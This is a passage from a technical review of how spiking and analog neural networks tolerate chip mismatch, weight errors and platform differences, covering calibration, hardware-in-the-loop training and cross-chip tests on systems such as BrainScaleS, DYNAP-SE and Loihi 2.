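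The researchers also tried to prove robustness instead of estimating it from samples. They replaced each weight with the interval from θ − ζ|θ| to θ + ζ|θ|, propagated the intervals through the network, and counted the inputs for which no weights within those limits could change the answer. Their method did better on this measure than ordinary training or noise alone, but only for ζ below 0.0005. A chip with a ζ of 0.1 has errors 200 times as large, so the proofs aren't useful for a real chip. The calculation can also underestimate robustness, because it allows combinations of neuron outputs that could never occur.

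### Random errors and worst-case errors

The non-spiking clothing classifier of Büchel, Faber and Muir, mentioned earlier, is the clearest example of how a mismatch test with random weight errors can miss far more damaging ones. Its accuracy was 91.40% without errors. At ζ = 0.1, it fell to 90.63% under random errors and 17.50% under the worst-case search.

The gap arises because, as with crafted inputs, random errors partly cancel and chosen ones add up. Suppose a neuron sums the input from 100 active synapses with a weight of 1. At ζ = 0.1, independent random errors change the sum by about 1, but if every error is 0.1 with the same sign, the sum changes by 10. A change that large is ten standard deviations from the mean, so it would practically never occur by chance on a manufactured chip. The 17.50% therefore does not estimate how bad an unlucky chip might be, and it should not be used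 to calculate yield.

It is still useful for comparing training methods. After training with the search, the clothing network scored 91.97% without errors and 78.41% under the worst-case search at ζ = 0.1. The search is a better stress test than random errors at that level, which hardly affect either network. But it is easier for a network trained against it, so Büchel, Faber and Muir also ran a search that directly maximised the task loss. Their networks still did best, and needed considerably larger weight errors than the others to fall below 70%. A search that stops after a few steps can miss worse combinations of errors, so 78.41% is not a guaranteed minimum.

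A report should always state which kind of error produced its robustness score, because a network could score either 90.63% or 17.50% at the same ζ, depending on the kind of error.

### Groups of neurons

Another way to reduce errors is to use several neurons where one would do. Saponati, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training*, combine this with a way of learning on the chip itself. Each output neuron has two control neurons during training. One fires when the output neuron spikes less than it should, and the other when it spikes more. Their spikes push the output neuron towards its target rate, and each input weight changes in proportion to this push whenever an input spike arrives:

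Δw = η · I_fb · s

Here η is the learning rate, I_fb is the feedback current from the control neurons and s is 1 if an input spike has just arrived. No computer has to store the network's history or calculate gradients. After training, the control neurons switch off.

Saponati and colleagues simulated a network with one layer of weights on the Yin-Yang task, which is to classify points by which of three regions of a yin-yang symbol they lie in. They trained the network with a random error of up to 20% in every parameter of the output and control neurons. Accuracy was stable up to 10% mismatch and fell significantly at higher levels. At 20%, replacing each neuron with a pair restored accuracy. If errors are independent, averaging over two neurons reduces a 20% error to about 14%, which is still above 10%, so averaging probably explains only part of the recovery. Learning may have corrected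 some of the remaining error. Much larger groups were slightly less accurate.

The network scored only 63% without mismatch, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A non-spiking network with one layer scored 66%. Both scores are low because a single layer cannot separate regions with curved borders. Mismatch might reduce accuracy far more on a task where the network scores 95% without it. An implementation of the same optimiser on DYNAP-SE uses ten neurons per unit, which suggests that two neurons per unit may be too few on a real chip.

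The errors were also present throughout training, so the weights adapted to one simulated chip. The result shows that learning can compensate for mismatch but gives no evidence that the trained weights would work on another chip.

The same limit applies to work by Biswas and colleagues, whose training penalty for low-precision weights can also account for a chip's known defects. If a memory bit is stuck, the penalty excludes every weight level that would need the other value of that bit. For device variation, they multiply the weight levels by a measured map of the chip's conductances. Compared with full precision, a 4-bit ResNet-18 lost 2.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet with 10% of its bits stuck, and 2.2 points when the conductances varied by 40%. Both networks were non-spiking, and both were trained with a map of the stuck bits or conductance variation they would be tested on.

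The paper's only results for spiking networks concern rounding. With 4-bit weights, the accuracy of two spiking networks on two sets of event-camera recordings changed by between −0.77 and +0.99 points. The 20% fault rate and 40% variability in the abstract are not results for spiking networks.

### Imitating a network with built-in correction

Büchel, Zendrikov and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised training of spiking neural networks for robust deployment*, did not use mismatch in training at all. They gave the network connections that correct errors as it runs, then taught it to copy a non-spiking network that could already do the task. The copied network, or teacher, is a dynamical system, meaning that its internal state changes over time according to fixed rules. The membrane potentials V in the spiking network follow

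dV/dt = −λV + input − Ω_f · o + Ω_s · o + k · Fᵀe

where λ is the leak rate and o contains the spikes. The fast connections Ω_f are fixed before training. They make neurons inhibit one another so that, together, they represent the teacher's state with few spikes, and when one neuron spikes too much or too little, the others compensate. The slow connections Ω_s learn to reproduce how the state changes. The last term feeds back the error e between the teacher's state and the spiking network's version of it, through the weights F. Its strength k falls in steps during training. If it stays high to the end, the network learns to rely on a correction that it will not have in use, and if it falls too fast, the network never learns to follow the teacher.

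In detecting a spoken wake phrase, a 128-neuron teacher network scored about 90% and its 768-neuron spiking copy about 87%. The researchers then simulated mismatch in weights, thresholds, biases and time constants, a more complete test than the heartbeat network received. They had measured a ζ of 0.1 to 0.2 for such parameters on DYNAP-SE. For each training method, they tested ten networks on ten simulated chips each and measured the mean squared error of the output signal. At 10% mismatch, the error was 0.016 for the spiking copy and 0.308 for a spiking network trained with ordinary gradients. At 20%, the errors were 0.047 and 0.565.

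These figures do not directly measure accuracy, since an output signal can be inaccurate and still fall on the right side of the decision threshold. The comparison also omits a network trained with weight noise, the obvious, less demanding alternative. The copy needs six times as many neurons as its teacher, enough to fill three quarters of a DYNAP-SE chip. Neurons on the successor chip, DYNAP-SE2, accept input from at most 64 others, whereas each neuron in a fully connected network of this size would receive 768 inputs. The simulations apparently did not impose this limit.

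The correcting connections also protected against dead neurons. The network compensated well when the researchers silenced 40% of its neurons in the middle of a run, but a version without the fast connections coped much worse. The spiking equation solver described in the section on lost spikes uses feedback in a similar way and tolerated the loss of about a third of its neurons.

### Whether tolerance carries over to other disturbances

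Weights that keep membrane potentials away from the threshold should help against several disturbances at once. With its new weights of 0.6 and 0.75, the two-synapse neuron still fires twice if noise lowers the last input by 0.05, if the last input spike comes one step late, if the time constant is 13% too short, or if the threshold is 10% too high. The original neuron lost a spike under each of these changes. But if the first spike on B goes missing, the new neuron fires only once, like the original, because a margin at the threshold can't replace a missing input.

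Experimental results are mixed. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a network with random thresholds tolerated weight noise and input noise much better than an ordinary network. This agrees with the reasoning above, since random thresholds and weight errors both change the distance between potential and threshold. But the thresholds were also random during the test, and averaging over random spikes may have helped as much as the training. Dropout prepared first-spike networks for deleted spikes, as the section on lost spikes described. When Büchel, Faber and Muir added attacks on inputs to training, the networks gained only a little protection against weight errors, mostly at large mismatch, and generally lost accuracy at small mismatch.

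The comparison of four methods by Büchel, Zendrikov and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that robustness is more than one property. FORCE is another way to train a spiking network to imitate a teacher. A reservoir has random, fixed connections, and training changes only its output weights. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Method | Error at 10% mismatch | Accuracy with rounded weights | Noise in the membrane potential |
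|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with correction | 0.016 | 81% at 4 bits | 82% to 67% as noise grows |
| Ordinary gradients | 0.308 | 87% at 4 bits | 56% at the strongest noise |
| FORCE | 0.301 | 85% at 5 bits, 50% at 3 | Best at every level |
| Reservoir | 6.19 | About 50% at every precision | Worsened steadily |

Each of the first three methods performs best in one column of the table. The first does best on the mismatch test but would be the wrong choice for a digital chip with 4-bit weights, so the mismatch test alone is not enough to choose a method. None of these networks was trained with the disturbance it was tested on, so the table compares their built-in tolerance.

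The most systematic evidence on training against one disturbance and testing with another comes from non-spiking networks. Wang and colleagues compared quantisation-aware training with noisy training, which adds Gaussian noise to the output of every layer. They measured the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance. For LeNet-5, a small image classifier, training with coarsely rounded 8-bit numbers raised the midpoint from 0.286 to 1.057 but lowered peak accuracy from 75% to about 70%. Noisy training raised the midpoint to 2.590. For ResNet-18, the midpoint rose from 0.495 to 0.665 with the best rounded version and to 3.023 with noisy training. Training for low precision therefore gives some protection against analog noise, but much less than training with the noise itself. Combining the two was no better than noisy training alone.

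The figures for noisy training overstate its benefit, though, because Wang and colleagues always set the training noise equal to the test noise. Each point on the curve comes from a network trained for exactly that noise strength, so the midpoint of 2.590 does not describe any single network.

In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, the same group (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) tested non-spiking networks at noise strengths that differed from those used in training. A LeNet-5 trained at a noise of 1.0 lost accuracy when the test noise differed from that value. To summarise performance for noise from 0.1 to 3.0, they divided the area under a network's accuracy curve by the area under the curve of separately trained networks, which they treated as an upper limit. Ordinary noisy training reached 72.3% of this limit on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

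Their remedy is to vary the strength of the noise during training. For each image, the program draws the strength from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.45 times the expected noise and a standard deviation of about 0.4 times. If the expected noise is 1.0, most images get between 0.05 and 0.85, and a few get more than 1. This raised the two scores to 97.3% and 89.9%, with almost no loss at the expected strength and no extra training time. It helped little when the expected noise was 0.3 or less, because the network was then seldom exposed to strong noise. The method accounts for uncertainty about the strength of the noise but not its type, so it does not show whether a network tolerates stuck bits or wrong time constants.

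The meaning of a good test score also depends on whether the network was trained with the same random errors used in the test. *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) uses both designs, with a network that recognises spoken digits. For weight noise, it draws new errors for every training batch and tests each network on 20 simulated chips not used in training, so a good score shows tolerance of unfamiliar chips. For mismatch in time constants, each network keeps one simulated chip through training and testing, so a good score shows only that training can adapt to a known chip. The study also adds each defect to networks trained without any, which shows how much of the tolerance comes from training. However, it trains and tests networks with only one defect at a time.

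To find out whether tolerance to one disturbance carries over to others, a tester can train one network per disturbance, test each network under all the disturbances, and put the scores in a grid. With weight errors, threshold errors, time-constant errors, rounding and deleted spikes, this takes five training runs and 25 tests, plus repeats with different random starting points. Most published scores cover only cases where the training and test disturbances match. The heartbeat network, for example, was trained against weight errors, and nobody has reported its accuracy with 10% errors in its time constants.

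## Whether robustness holds on another copy of the same chip

A network that tolerates simulated mismatch should also work on real analog chips, including untested copies. Loading one network onto several chips of the same design and comparing the results would test this directly. Only analog chips need this test, and published results from it seem to be rare for spiking networks. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained and tested on the same chip.

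### Loading one network on several chips

The tester trains a network, freezes its weights, and loads the same weights on every chip. The chips should be selected at random, ideally from more than one production batch, because chips from the same batch may share manufacturing errors. Each chip classifies the whole test set several times so the tester can separate noise between trials from mismatch.

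The tester should run this procedure before and after calibration. If the chips score between 60% and 90% before calibration and between 94% and 96% after it, the network is robust only on calibrated chips, so the manufacturer has to calibrate every chip it sells.

Testing a few chips reveals little about yield. If five chips all pass, the formula used earlier for simulated chips gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of chips fail. With ten chips the limit is 26%, and it takes 59 chips, all passing, to lower it to 5%. Testing a few physical chips is more useful as a check on the simulation. If the real chips score much lower than the simulated ones, the simulated mismatch is too small or leaves something out.

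### Weight transfer, calibration and training in the loop

Weight transfer takes the least work because the user loads weights trained in software and does no further training. The network therefore has to tolerate whatever errors the chip has.

Calibration reduces those errors by measuring each circuit and adjusting its settings. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues, 2017) describes this process for a synaptic time constant on the BrainScaleS wafer system. The calibration routine tries a range of control settings on each neuron and measures the time constant that each setting produces. A curve fitted to these measurements gives the setting needed for a desired time constant.

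After calibration, time constants still varied by about 10% from neuron to neuron, and firing thresholds by 0.5%. The resting potential, the voltage to which a neuron returns without input, also varied by 10%. If that is a percentage of the voltage itself, the variation is 4 millivolts, more than the 2.5 millivolts between the resting potential and the threshold, so some neurons would spike without any input.

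Most of the remaining variation came from the wafer's analog memory, which stores a slightly different value each time the user writes a parameter. Petrovici and colleagues found that this rewriting was the main source of variation between trials, and that parameters varied much less between writes. A test that loads the settings once and runs the network a hundred times will therefore miss this variation. Petrovici and colleagues also describe excluding the neurons that vary most, which leaves fewer but more uniform neurons.

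Calibration is harder on DYNAP-SE, where the neurons in a core share their settings. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* measured how the output rate of pairs of neurons depended on input rate and weight, and used the curves to choose a workable range of weights. *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (2024), which presents a simulator for DYNAP-SE, calls it critical to calibrate each chip manually once before deploying a network.

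Hardware-in-the-loop training continues the training on the chip itself. For each batch of examples, the chip runs the network while a computer records the activity, calculates how each weight should change, and writes the new weights to the chip. If a synapse is 20% too weak, the neuron it feeds spikes too rarely. This causes an error in the recorded output, and training tends to raise the weight until the error disappears, without anyone having to measure the synapse.

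The three methods differ in what the user has to repeat for each new chip or network.

| Method | For each new chip | For each new network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight transfer | Load the weights | Train once in software |
| Weight transfer after calibration | Measure and adjust the circuits, then load the weights | Train once in software |
| Training in the loop | Train every network on that chip | Train on every chip |

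For 1,000 chips that each run five networks, calibration takes 1,000 rounds of measurement, while training in the loop takes 5,000 training runs. Weis, Spilger and colleagues (2020), in *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, also argue for calibration because users can reuse one set of calibration data for many networks.

### The BrainScaleS wafer: 97%, 72%, 95%

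Schmitt and colleagues compared weight transfer with training in the loop on a system of 384 chips on one uncut silicon wafer. Their network had 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 15 neurons and five output neurons, and it classified 10-by-10-pixel images of five handwritten digits (0, 1, 4, 6 and 7). They trained a non-spiking version in software, converted it to a rate-coded spiking network, loaded it on the calibrated hardware, and then continued training in the loop. They did this 130 times with different hardware neurons and starting weights.

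| Stage | Accuracy | Middle half of the 130 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 97% | Negligible spread |
| After weight transfer | 72% | 62% to 84% |
| After training in the loop | 95% | 93% to 96% |

The recovery took only 40 training steps, according to *Pattern representation and recognition with accelerated analog neuromorphic systems* (2017), which reports the same experiment. The weight updates did not have to be precise. Schmitt and colleagues calculated them by putting the spike rates measured on the hardware into the equations of the non-spiking network. Most weights changed only slightly.

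Mismatch explains only part of the drop from 97% to 72%, because the transfer also replaced non-spiking units with spiking neurons, rounded the weights to 4 bits, and turned pixel values into random spike trains. The spread between runs is better evidence of the effect of mismatch. The software networks were almost equally accurate, so the range from 62% to 84% probably depended mainly on which circuits each network used.

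A network placed on 130 different sets of circuits is much like a network on 130 small chips. The 72% and its spread are therefore a rough forecast of what buyers would get if a manufacturer loaded software weights onto every copy. The 95% is not a forecast of this, because it comes from 130 networks that each trained on their own circuits.

BrainScaleS-2, the newer chip, lost much less accuracy in the transfer. Weis and colleagues used it in a non-spiking mode, in which the neurons only add up their input, to classify all ten digits. A network with 6-bit weights scored 98.10% in software and 92.13% after transfer to the calibrated chip, so the error rate was still about four times higher on the chip than in software. Training with the chip in the loop raised the score to 98.01%.

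Weis and colleagues also trained a smaller network in the loop on a deliberately uncalibrated chip, where the strength of the synaptic input differed by up to a factor of four between neurons. After one pass through the training images, it reached 96.07% accuracy, compared with 96.31% on the calibrated chip. Lower weight precision would explain this small loss. A neuron whose synapses are four times too strong needs weights four times smaller, so it can use only a quarter of the 64 weight levels, or 4 bits instead of 6. Rounding the weights to 4 bits in software reduced accuracy by a similar amount, from 97.36% to 96.99%.

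### Detuning a chip on purpose

Cramer and colleagues measured how well training in the loop can correct mismatch in a spiking network. On BrainScaleS-2, the computer can read both the spikes and the membrane potentials, sampling each neuron every 1.7 microseconds. It inserts these measurements into a software model of the network, in place of the values the model would have calculated, then uses the model to compute the weight updates.

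On a calibrated chip, the networks came close to the accuracy of software versions of the same size without hardware limits. The table gives test accuracy in percent. For the augmented rows, the researchers rotated the training images or shifted training spikes to neighbouring input channels, and also used dropout for the digits.

| Task | Software | Trained in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.5 | 97.2 |
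| Handwritten digits, augmented | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Pictures of clothing | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Spoken digits | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Spoken digits, augmented | 79.9 | 80.6 |

On spoken digits, the chip scored five points higher than software without augmentation. Cramer and colleagues suspect that the chip's random noise kept the network from memorising the training examples, which would also explain why augmentation in software closed most of the gap.

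To test mismatch, they used the calibration routine to add variation between the chip's neurons. They gave each neuron its own targets for the time constants and threshold, drawn at random around the intended values with a standard deviation between 0% and 50%. The highest levels were well above the mismatch of an uncalibrated chip. They varied the time constants and thresholds separately and then together, with five random seeds for each setting, and trained the digit network each time. The software model that calculated the updates still assumed perfect circuits.

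Detuning of up to 30% hardly affected training in the loop. Beyond that, the training error rose gradually, while the test error stayed about the same except at the highest level of detuning. Some networks failed at extreme settings because neurons spiked without any input. Even on the calibrated chip, weight transfer was less accurate than training in the loop, and the gap grew greatly as detuning increased.

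This is good evidence that training in the loop could replace calibration on chips like BrainScaleS-2. It covers thresholds and time constants, which simulated mismatch tests often omit. But each network was tested on the same detuned circuits it was trained on, and Cramer and colleagues report no test on a second chip. They could have approximated such a test with the same equipment by training at one random detuning and testing at another.

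### Why weights trained on one chip may not suit the next

Training in the loop adjusts the weights to one chip's errors, which another chip does not share. Suppose a synapse multiplies its weight by 1 + ε₁ on chip 1 and by 1 + ε₂ on chip 2, where both errors have a standard deviation of ζ. If training on chip 1 corrects the error completely, it stores w / (1 + ε₁) instead of the ideal weight w. Chip 2 then applies

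w · (1 + ε₂) / (1 + ε₁) ≈ w · (1 + ε₂ − ε₁)

The standard deviation of the error is now √2 · ζ, because the second chip adds its own error to a correction meant for the first. With a ζ of 0.1, the weights on chip 2 are typically off by 14%, compared with 10% for weights transferred directly from software. A network trained in the loop could therefore do worse on a second chip than one trained only in software.

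Some of what the network learns on one copy should carry over to others, though, because all copies of a chip round weights in the same way and have similar voltage limits and noise levels. Which effect is larger probably depends on the chip. To find out, a tester would compare three sets of weights on chip 2: those from software, those trained in the loop on chip 1, and those trained in the loop on chip 2 itself.

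In simulations reported in *A Supervised Learning Algorithm for Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), a spiking network lost accuracy when its thresholds varied at test time but not in training. Training with random threshold variation reduced the drop in accuracy, most effectively when the amount of variation matched the test. Training with the simulated chip's exact thresholds also kept the drop small, but this requires measuring every threshold on every chip.

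*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) makes a more complete comparison, though with simulated, non-spiking circuits. The researchers copied software weights into circuits whose transistors had random errors in their switching voltage. With errors of 1.3 millivolts, the circuits scored 93.3%. With errors of 5 millivolts, which represent smaller transistors, the median score of ten simulated chips was 76.7% and the worst was 53%. Part of the loss occurred because each chip scaled the scores of its output classes differently and so chose some classes too often. Retraining the four worst chips on their own circuits raised their scores from 53–63% to 88–96%. The paper does not report how the retrained weights performed on the other simulated chips.

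### Changes after training

A chip's behaviour can also drift after its network is trained. Göltz, Kriener and colleagues (2019) studied this with a first-spike code in *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times*. On BrainScaleS-2, where parameters still varied by about 5% after calibration, training in the loop gave 96.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.4% in software. This method calculates the weight updates from spike times measured on the chip. In simulations, this made training much more stable than using the times that ideal neurons would have produced.

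Göltz and colleagues simulated ten networks trained with ideal parameters, then shifted the thresholds or time constants and tested the networks without retraining. The networks coped well with shifts much larger than temperature changes would cause on BrainScaleS-2. The simulation apparently gave all neurons the same shift, so it resembles a warmer chip, or a copy on which every circuit is slightly off in the same direction, more than a copy with independent errors. A shared shift is fairly mild, because it tends to preserve the order of the output spikes.

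They also deleted hidden neurons from the trained networks, choosing them at random ten times for each network. With 5% of the hidden neurons deleted, at least half the cases scored 92.3% or more, compared with an average of about 97% before deletion.

When Cramer and colleagues silenced 15% of the hidden neurons on the chip, the test error increased by 10% in a network trained with 40% dropout and by 37% in one trained without it. They do not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. From a starting error of 2.5%, relative increases would give errors of about 2.8% and 3.4%, while percentage points would give 12.5% and 39.5%. The losses that Göltz and colleagues found with only 5% of neurons missing make percentage points more plausible. In either case, dropout made the network much more resilient to dead neurons. This protection does not depend on which neurons die,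 so it should also help on another copy of the chip.

### How much copies of a chip differ

Calculations about a second chip usually assume that its errors are a new random draw of the same size as those on the first. *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Friedmann, Schemmel and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements relevant to this assumption, made on three copies of a prototype chip for the next generation of the BrainScaleS system. Each synapse contains a sensor that responds to the time between input and output spikes, so the chip can adjust its weights by spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

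Across 672 synapses on the three chips, the sensor's response to an output spike followed by an input spike averaged 400 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 140 (ζ = 0.35). For the opposite order, measured on 800 synapses, it averaged 600 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 180 (ζ = 0.30). Repeated measurements of the same synapse varied by only about 8 millivolts, so nearly all of the spread came from mismatch.

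The researchers also looked at 32 synapses on one chip that shared a single readout channel. Their responses varied about as much as those of the full sample, and their time constants varied slightly less (a spread of 8 microseconds instead of 10, around an average of 30). Most of the variation was therefore between neighbouring circuits rather than between chips. This supports treating a new copy of the chip as a fresh random draw, at least for these circuits.

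Friedmann and colleagues corrected each chip's readings for a constant readout offset, which removed one error shared across the whole chip from the measurements. A calibrated chip would also vary less than those they measured, because they left the four calibration bits in each synapse unused. They ran no classification task, so the measurements give the size of the mismatch but not its effect on accuracy.

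Calibration doesn't make copies of a chip interchangeable. BrainScaleS-2 chips still differ in their components, calibration and overall behaviour, according to *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023).

### Five copies of a non-spiking chip

The best example of testing across copies comes from a conventional neural network. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues built an analog chip that stores its weights as the sizes of tiny capacitors (*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, 2025). The weights are fixed at manufacture, so nobody can retrain the network on the chip, and every copy is a case of weight transfer. The network has 64 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 4 outputs, and recognises whether an arrow in an 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white image points up, down, left or right.

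The researchers had ten chips made and picked five at random. Each of the five classified all 4,078 test images ten times. The software network scored 98.65%, and each chip's average accuracy was between 0.84 and 2.18 points lower. The standard deviation between repeats on the same chip was below 0.14 points, so the differences between chips were not trial noise.

A model of the circuit layout had predicted a loss of 0.39 points before manufacture. Across all chips and repeats, 90.3% of the images always got the same answer as in software. When a neuron gave a wrong output, the two voltages it compares were usually almost equal, with a predicted difference below 30 millivolts in 89% of cases. Such neurons are the analog counterpart of spiking neurons whose potential is close to the threshold.

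This report gives almost everything a reader needs to check it, including how the researchers chose the chips, how many they tested, the results for each chip, the trial noise, the software baseline and the likely cause of the errors. Its main weakness is the number of chips. All five stayed within 2.2 points of software, but by the calculation above, up to 45% of chips could still do worse. Testing the other five would have taken little extra work and, if they had done as well, lowered that limit to 26%. The task is also easy, so it is a mild test of the hardware.

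### Spiking networks on DYNAP-SE2

Among spiking studies, *Gradient-descent hardware-aware training and deployment for mixed-signal Neuromorphic processors* (Cakal, Maryada and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing a network meant to work on any copy of a chip. They trained a network entirely in software, with simulated mismatch that changed at intervals during training, and loaded it on the DYNAP-SE2 chip without tuning the hardware by hand. If this works reliably, a manufacturer could avoid calibrating each chip and training the network on it.

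The test used only two neurons with 60 input channels, which learned to recognise two fixed patterns of random spikes, each half a second long. One neuron should fire much more than the other for the first pattern and much less for the second. For any other random pattern, the two should fire about equally. The table gives the higher firing rate divided by the lower one.

| Input | Simulation | Simulation with 4-bit weights | Chip |
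|---|---|---|---|
| First learned pattern | 11.7 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Second learned pattern | 5.1 | 2.5 | Over 100 |
| Other patterns, average | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Other patterns, highest | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The chip distinguished the learned patterns from the others, but the neuron that should respond fired far less often than in simulation, at 18 and 36 spikes per second compared with 164 and 122. At such low rates, one stray spike can change the ratios substantially. The ratio of 9.0, for example, corresponds to nine spikes against one over half a second, and one more stray spike would halve it.

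Cakal and colleagues tested only ten unfamiliar patterns on the hardware, compared with 1,000 in simulation, because each hardware test took at least five minutes of manual work. Their published code connects to the first board it finds, and they report no comparison between boards. In the abstract they describe the method as promising for real-world applications, and in the introduction they write of robust deployment "at scale", but results from two neurons cannot support either claim. They call for further studies under different levels of mismatch and with other networks.

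Newer work on this family of chips has moved towards training in the loop. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) uses DYNAP-SE as a reservoir and trains a separate module that adjusts the strength of its synapses to suit the input. The computer can't calculate how the chip's neurons will respond to such an adjustment, so the researchers measured it. They recorded the chip's response to all the training examples at 16 combinations of two settings, twice each, and fitted a curve to each neuron's firing rate. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of settings that they limited the method to two.

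Those curves describe the neurons of one physical chip, so a second copy would need its own recordings. A manufacturer could record from every chip for a few laboratory instruments, but hardly for a million sensors. Sensors need a network that works without separate recordings for each chip, as Cakal and colleagues intended. The evidence for such a network would be the accuracy of each of ten or more DYNAP-SE2 chips on a larger task, before and after calibration.

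## Whether robustness holds on a different type of chip

Copies of the same digital chip give the same answers, but digital chips of different designs may not, because each design calculates the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in its own way. A network trained with one version of the calculation can lose much of its accuracy under another.

The broadest evidence comes from *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (2024), in which Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues ran the same trained networks on seven software simulators and four digital chips (Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2, Xylo and Speck). Speck, made by SynSense, combines an event camera with a spiking processor for images.

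### One description, many approximations

The Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation (NIR) is a file format that describes a network as a graph. The nodes are standard operations, such as a weight matrix or a layer of neurons, and the connections show which output feeds which input. NIR describes a leaky neuron with an equation in continuous time:

τ · dv/dt = v_leak − v + R · i

Here v is the membrane potential, v_leak is the resting potential, and R scales the input current i. The equation doesn't specify a time step or a number of bits, so each platform has to turn it into an update rule that its software or circuits can run. *SNN-MLIR* (2026), which presents a compiler for NIR files, likewise notes that the format defines what a network means but not how to divide time into steps, round values or schedule the computation.

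A shared format reduces the number of converters needed to connect seven simulators to four chips from 28, one for each pair, to eleven. It also makes the comparison fair, since every platform starts from the same weights and time constants.

Pedersen and colleagues compared the platforms on a single neuron and two tasks. The first task was to classify N-MNIST, a set of event-camera recordings of handwritten digits, with a feed-forward network that they trained as a non-spiking network and then converted to a spiking one. The second was to recognise seven Braille characters from the pressure readings of an artificial fingertip. For this they trained two recurrent networks in snnTorch, a Python library for spiking networks. One resets its neurons by subtraction and the other resets them to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means there is no result.

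| Platform | Type | Digits, feed-forward | Braille, reset by subtraction | Braille, reset to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snnTorch | Simulator | 97.9 | 92.1 | 95.0 |
| Norse | Simulator | 98.1 | 93.57 | 94.29 |
| Spyx | Simulator | 97.1 | 92.12 | 84.29 |
| Nengo | Simulator | 98.1 | 78.6 | 55.7 |
| Rockpool | Simulator | – | 71.4 | – |
| Sinabs | Simulator | 98.5 | – | – |
| SpiNNaker2 | Chip | 98.2 | 93.57 | 85.0 |
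| Loihi 2 | Chip | 98.2 | – | 48.6 |
| Xylo | Chip | – | 85.71 | – |
| Speck | Chip | 95.4 | – | – |

The seventh simulator, Intel's Lava, shares the Loihi 2 row because it reproduces the chip bit for bit.

The digit network scored between 95.4% and 98.5% on every platform, with a mean of 97.7% and a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The Braille networks scored between 48.6% and 94.29% on platforms other than snnTorch. The Braille percentages match whole numbers out of 140 test readings, so SpiNNaker2's lead over snnTorch with reset by subtraction is only two readings. The losses on Nengo and Loihi 2 are far too large to be due to chance.

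Pedersen and colleagues measured all of these accuracies without adding noise or other disturbances. The results still matter for robustness, because a degradation curve measured in snnTorch starts at 95% and cannot describe a chip on which the same network starts at 48.6%.

Rounding explains only part of the losses. Nengo ran in floating point on an ordinary processor and still lost 39 points with reset to zero. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 both store weights in 8 bits, but their scores differ by 36 points. Xylo, which uses short integers throughout, did better than Rockpool, the floating-point simulator from the same company.

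### Four differences in the neuron

Nengo and Rockpool calculate the leak factor β from the time constant τ with the exact formula, e^(−Δt/τ), while snnTorch, Norse and Lava use the approximation 1 − Δt/τ. The two are almost the same when the time constant is many steps long. For a β of 0.9 in snnTorch, Nengo uses 0.905, but for a β of 0.5 it uses 0.61, and the neuron retains its input noticeably longer. The Braille data came in steps of 5 milliseconds, which are long enough for the difference to matter if a time constant is only 10 or 20 milliseconds.

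The results for reset by subtraction fit this explanation. Norse and Spyx, which share snnTorch's approximation, matched its accuracy. Nengo, Rockpool and Xylo, which use the exact factor or imitate it with bit shifts, lost 6 to 21 points. SpiNNaker2's software supports both versions. The leak factor cannot explain the result on Loihi 2, though, because Lava uses the same approximation as snnTorch.

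According to Pedersen and colleagues, Rockpool and Sinabs compare the potential with the threshold before the leak acts on the new input, whereas most other simulators apply the leak first. To show the effect, the table gives the potential at the threshold check for the two-synapse neuron from the first section, which has a β of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and reset by subtraction.

| Step | Input | Add input, check, then leak | Add input, leak, then check |
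|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.630 |
| 2 | | 0.630 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.067, spike | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.760 | 1.494, spike |
| 5 | | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.116, spike | 0.850 |

The same input gives spikes at steps 3 and 6 under one order and a single spike at step 4 under the other. Lowering the threshold of the neuron that leaks first from 1 to 0.9 removes this difference. Its potential at the check is then always 0.9 times the other neuron's, so both spike at steps 3 and 6. A converter programmed with both rules can make this correction automatically.

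**The one-step delay.** Loihi 2 uses the potential from the previous step to determine whether a neuron spikes, before it adds the new input. Its spikes therefore come one step late, at steps 4 and 7 in the example. Changing the threshold cannot correct this delay. In a feed-forward network, each layer adds one more step of delay, which hardly matters when the output neurons count spikes over hundreds of steps.

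**The reset rule.** A neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 that receives 0.7 at every step fires about 70 times in 100 steps if the reset subtracts the threshold and keeps the excess, but 50 times if it resets to zero. An accuracy test can miss this difference. Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, simulated one set of weights for a small feed-forward digit network twice, once with the usual rules of training software and once with a one-step delay, reset to zero and rounded potentials, as on Loihi. The network scored 94.1% and 92.2% respectively, a gap of five images out of 256. In this network and a gesture network, both convolutional, most of the deeper layers fired 1.3 to 3.5 times as often under the software rules. A tester who takes firing rates from the training software would therefore overestimate the chip's energy use and spike traffic.

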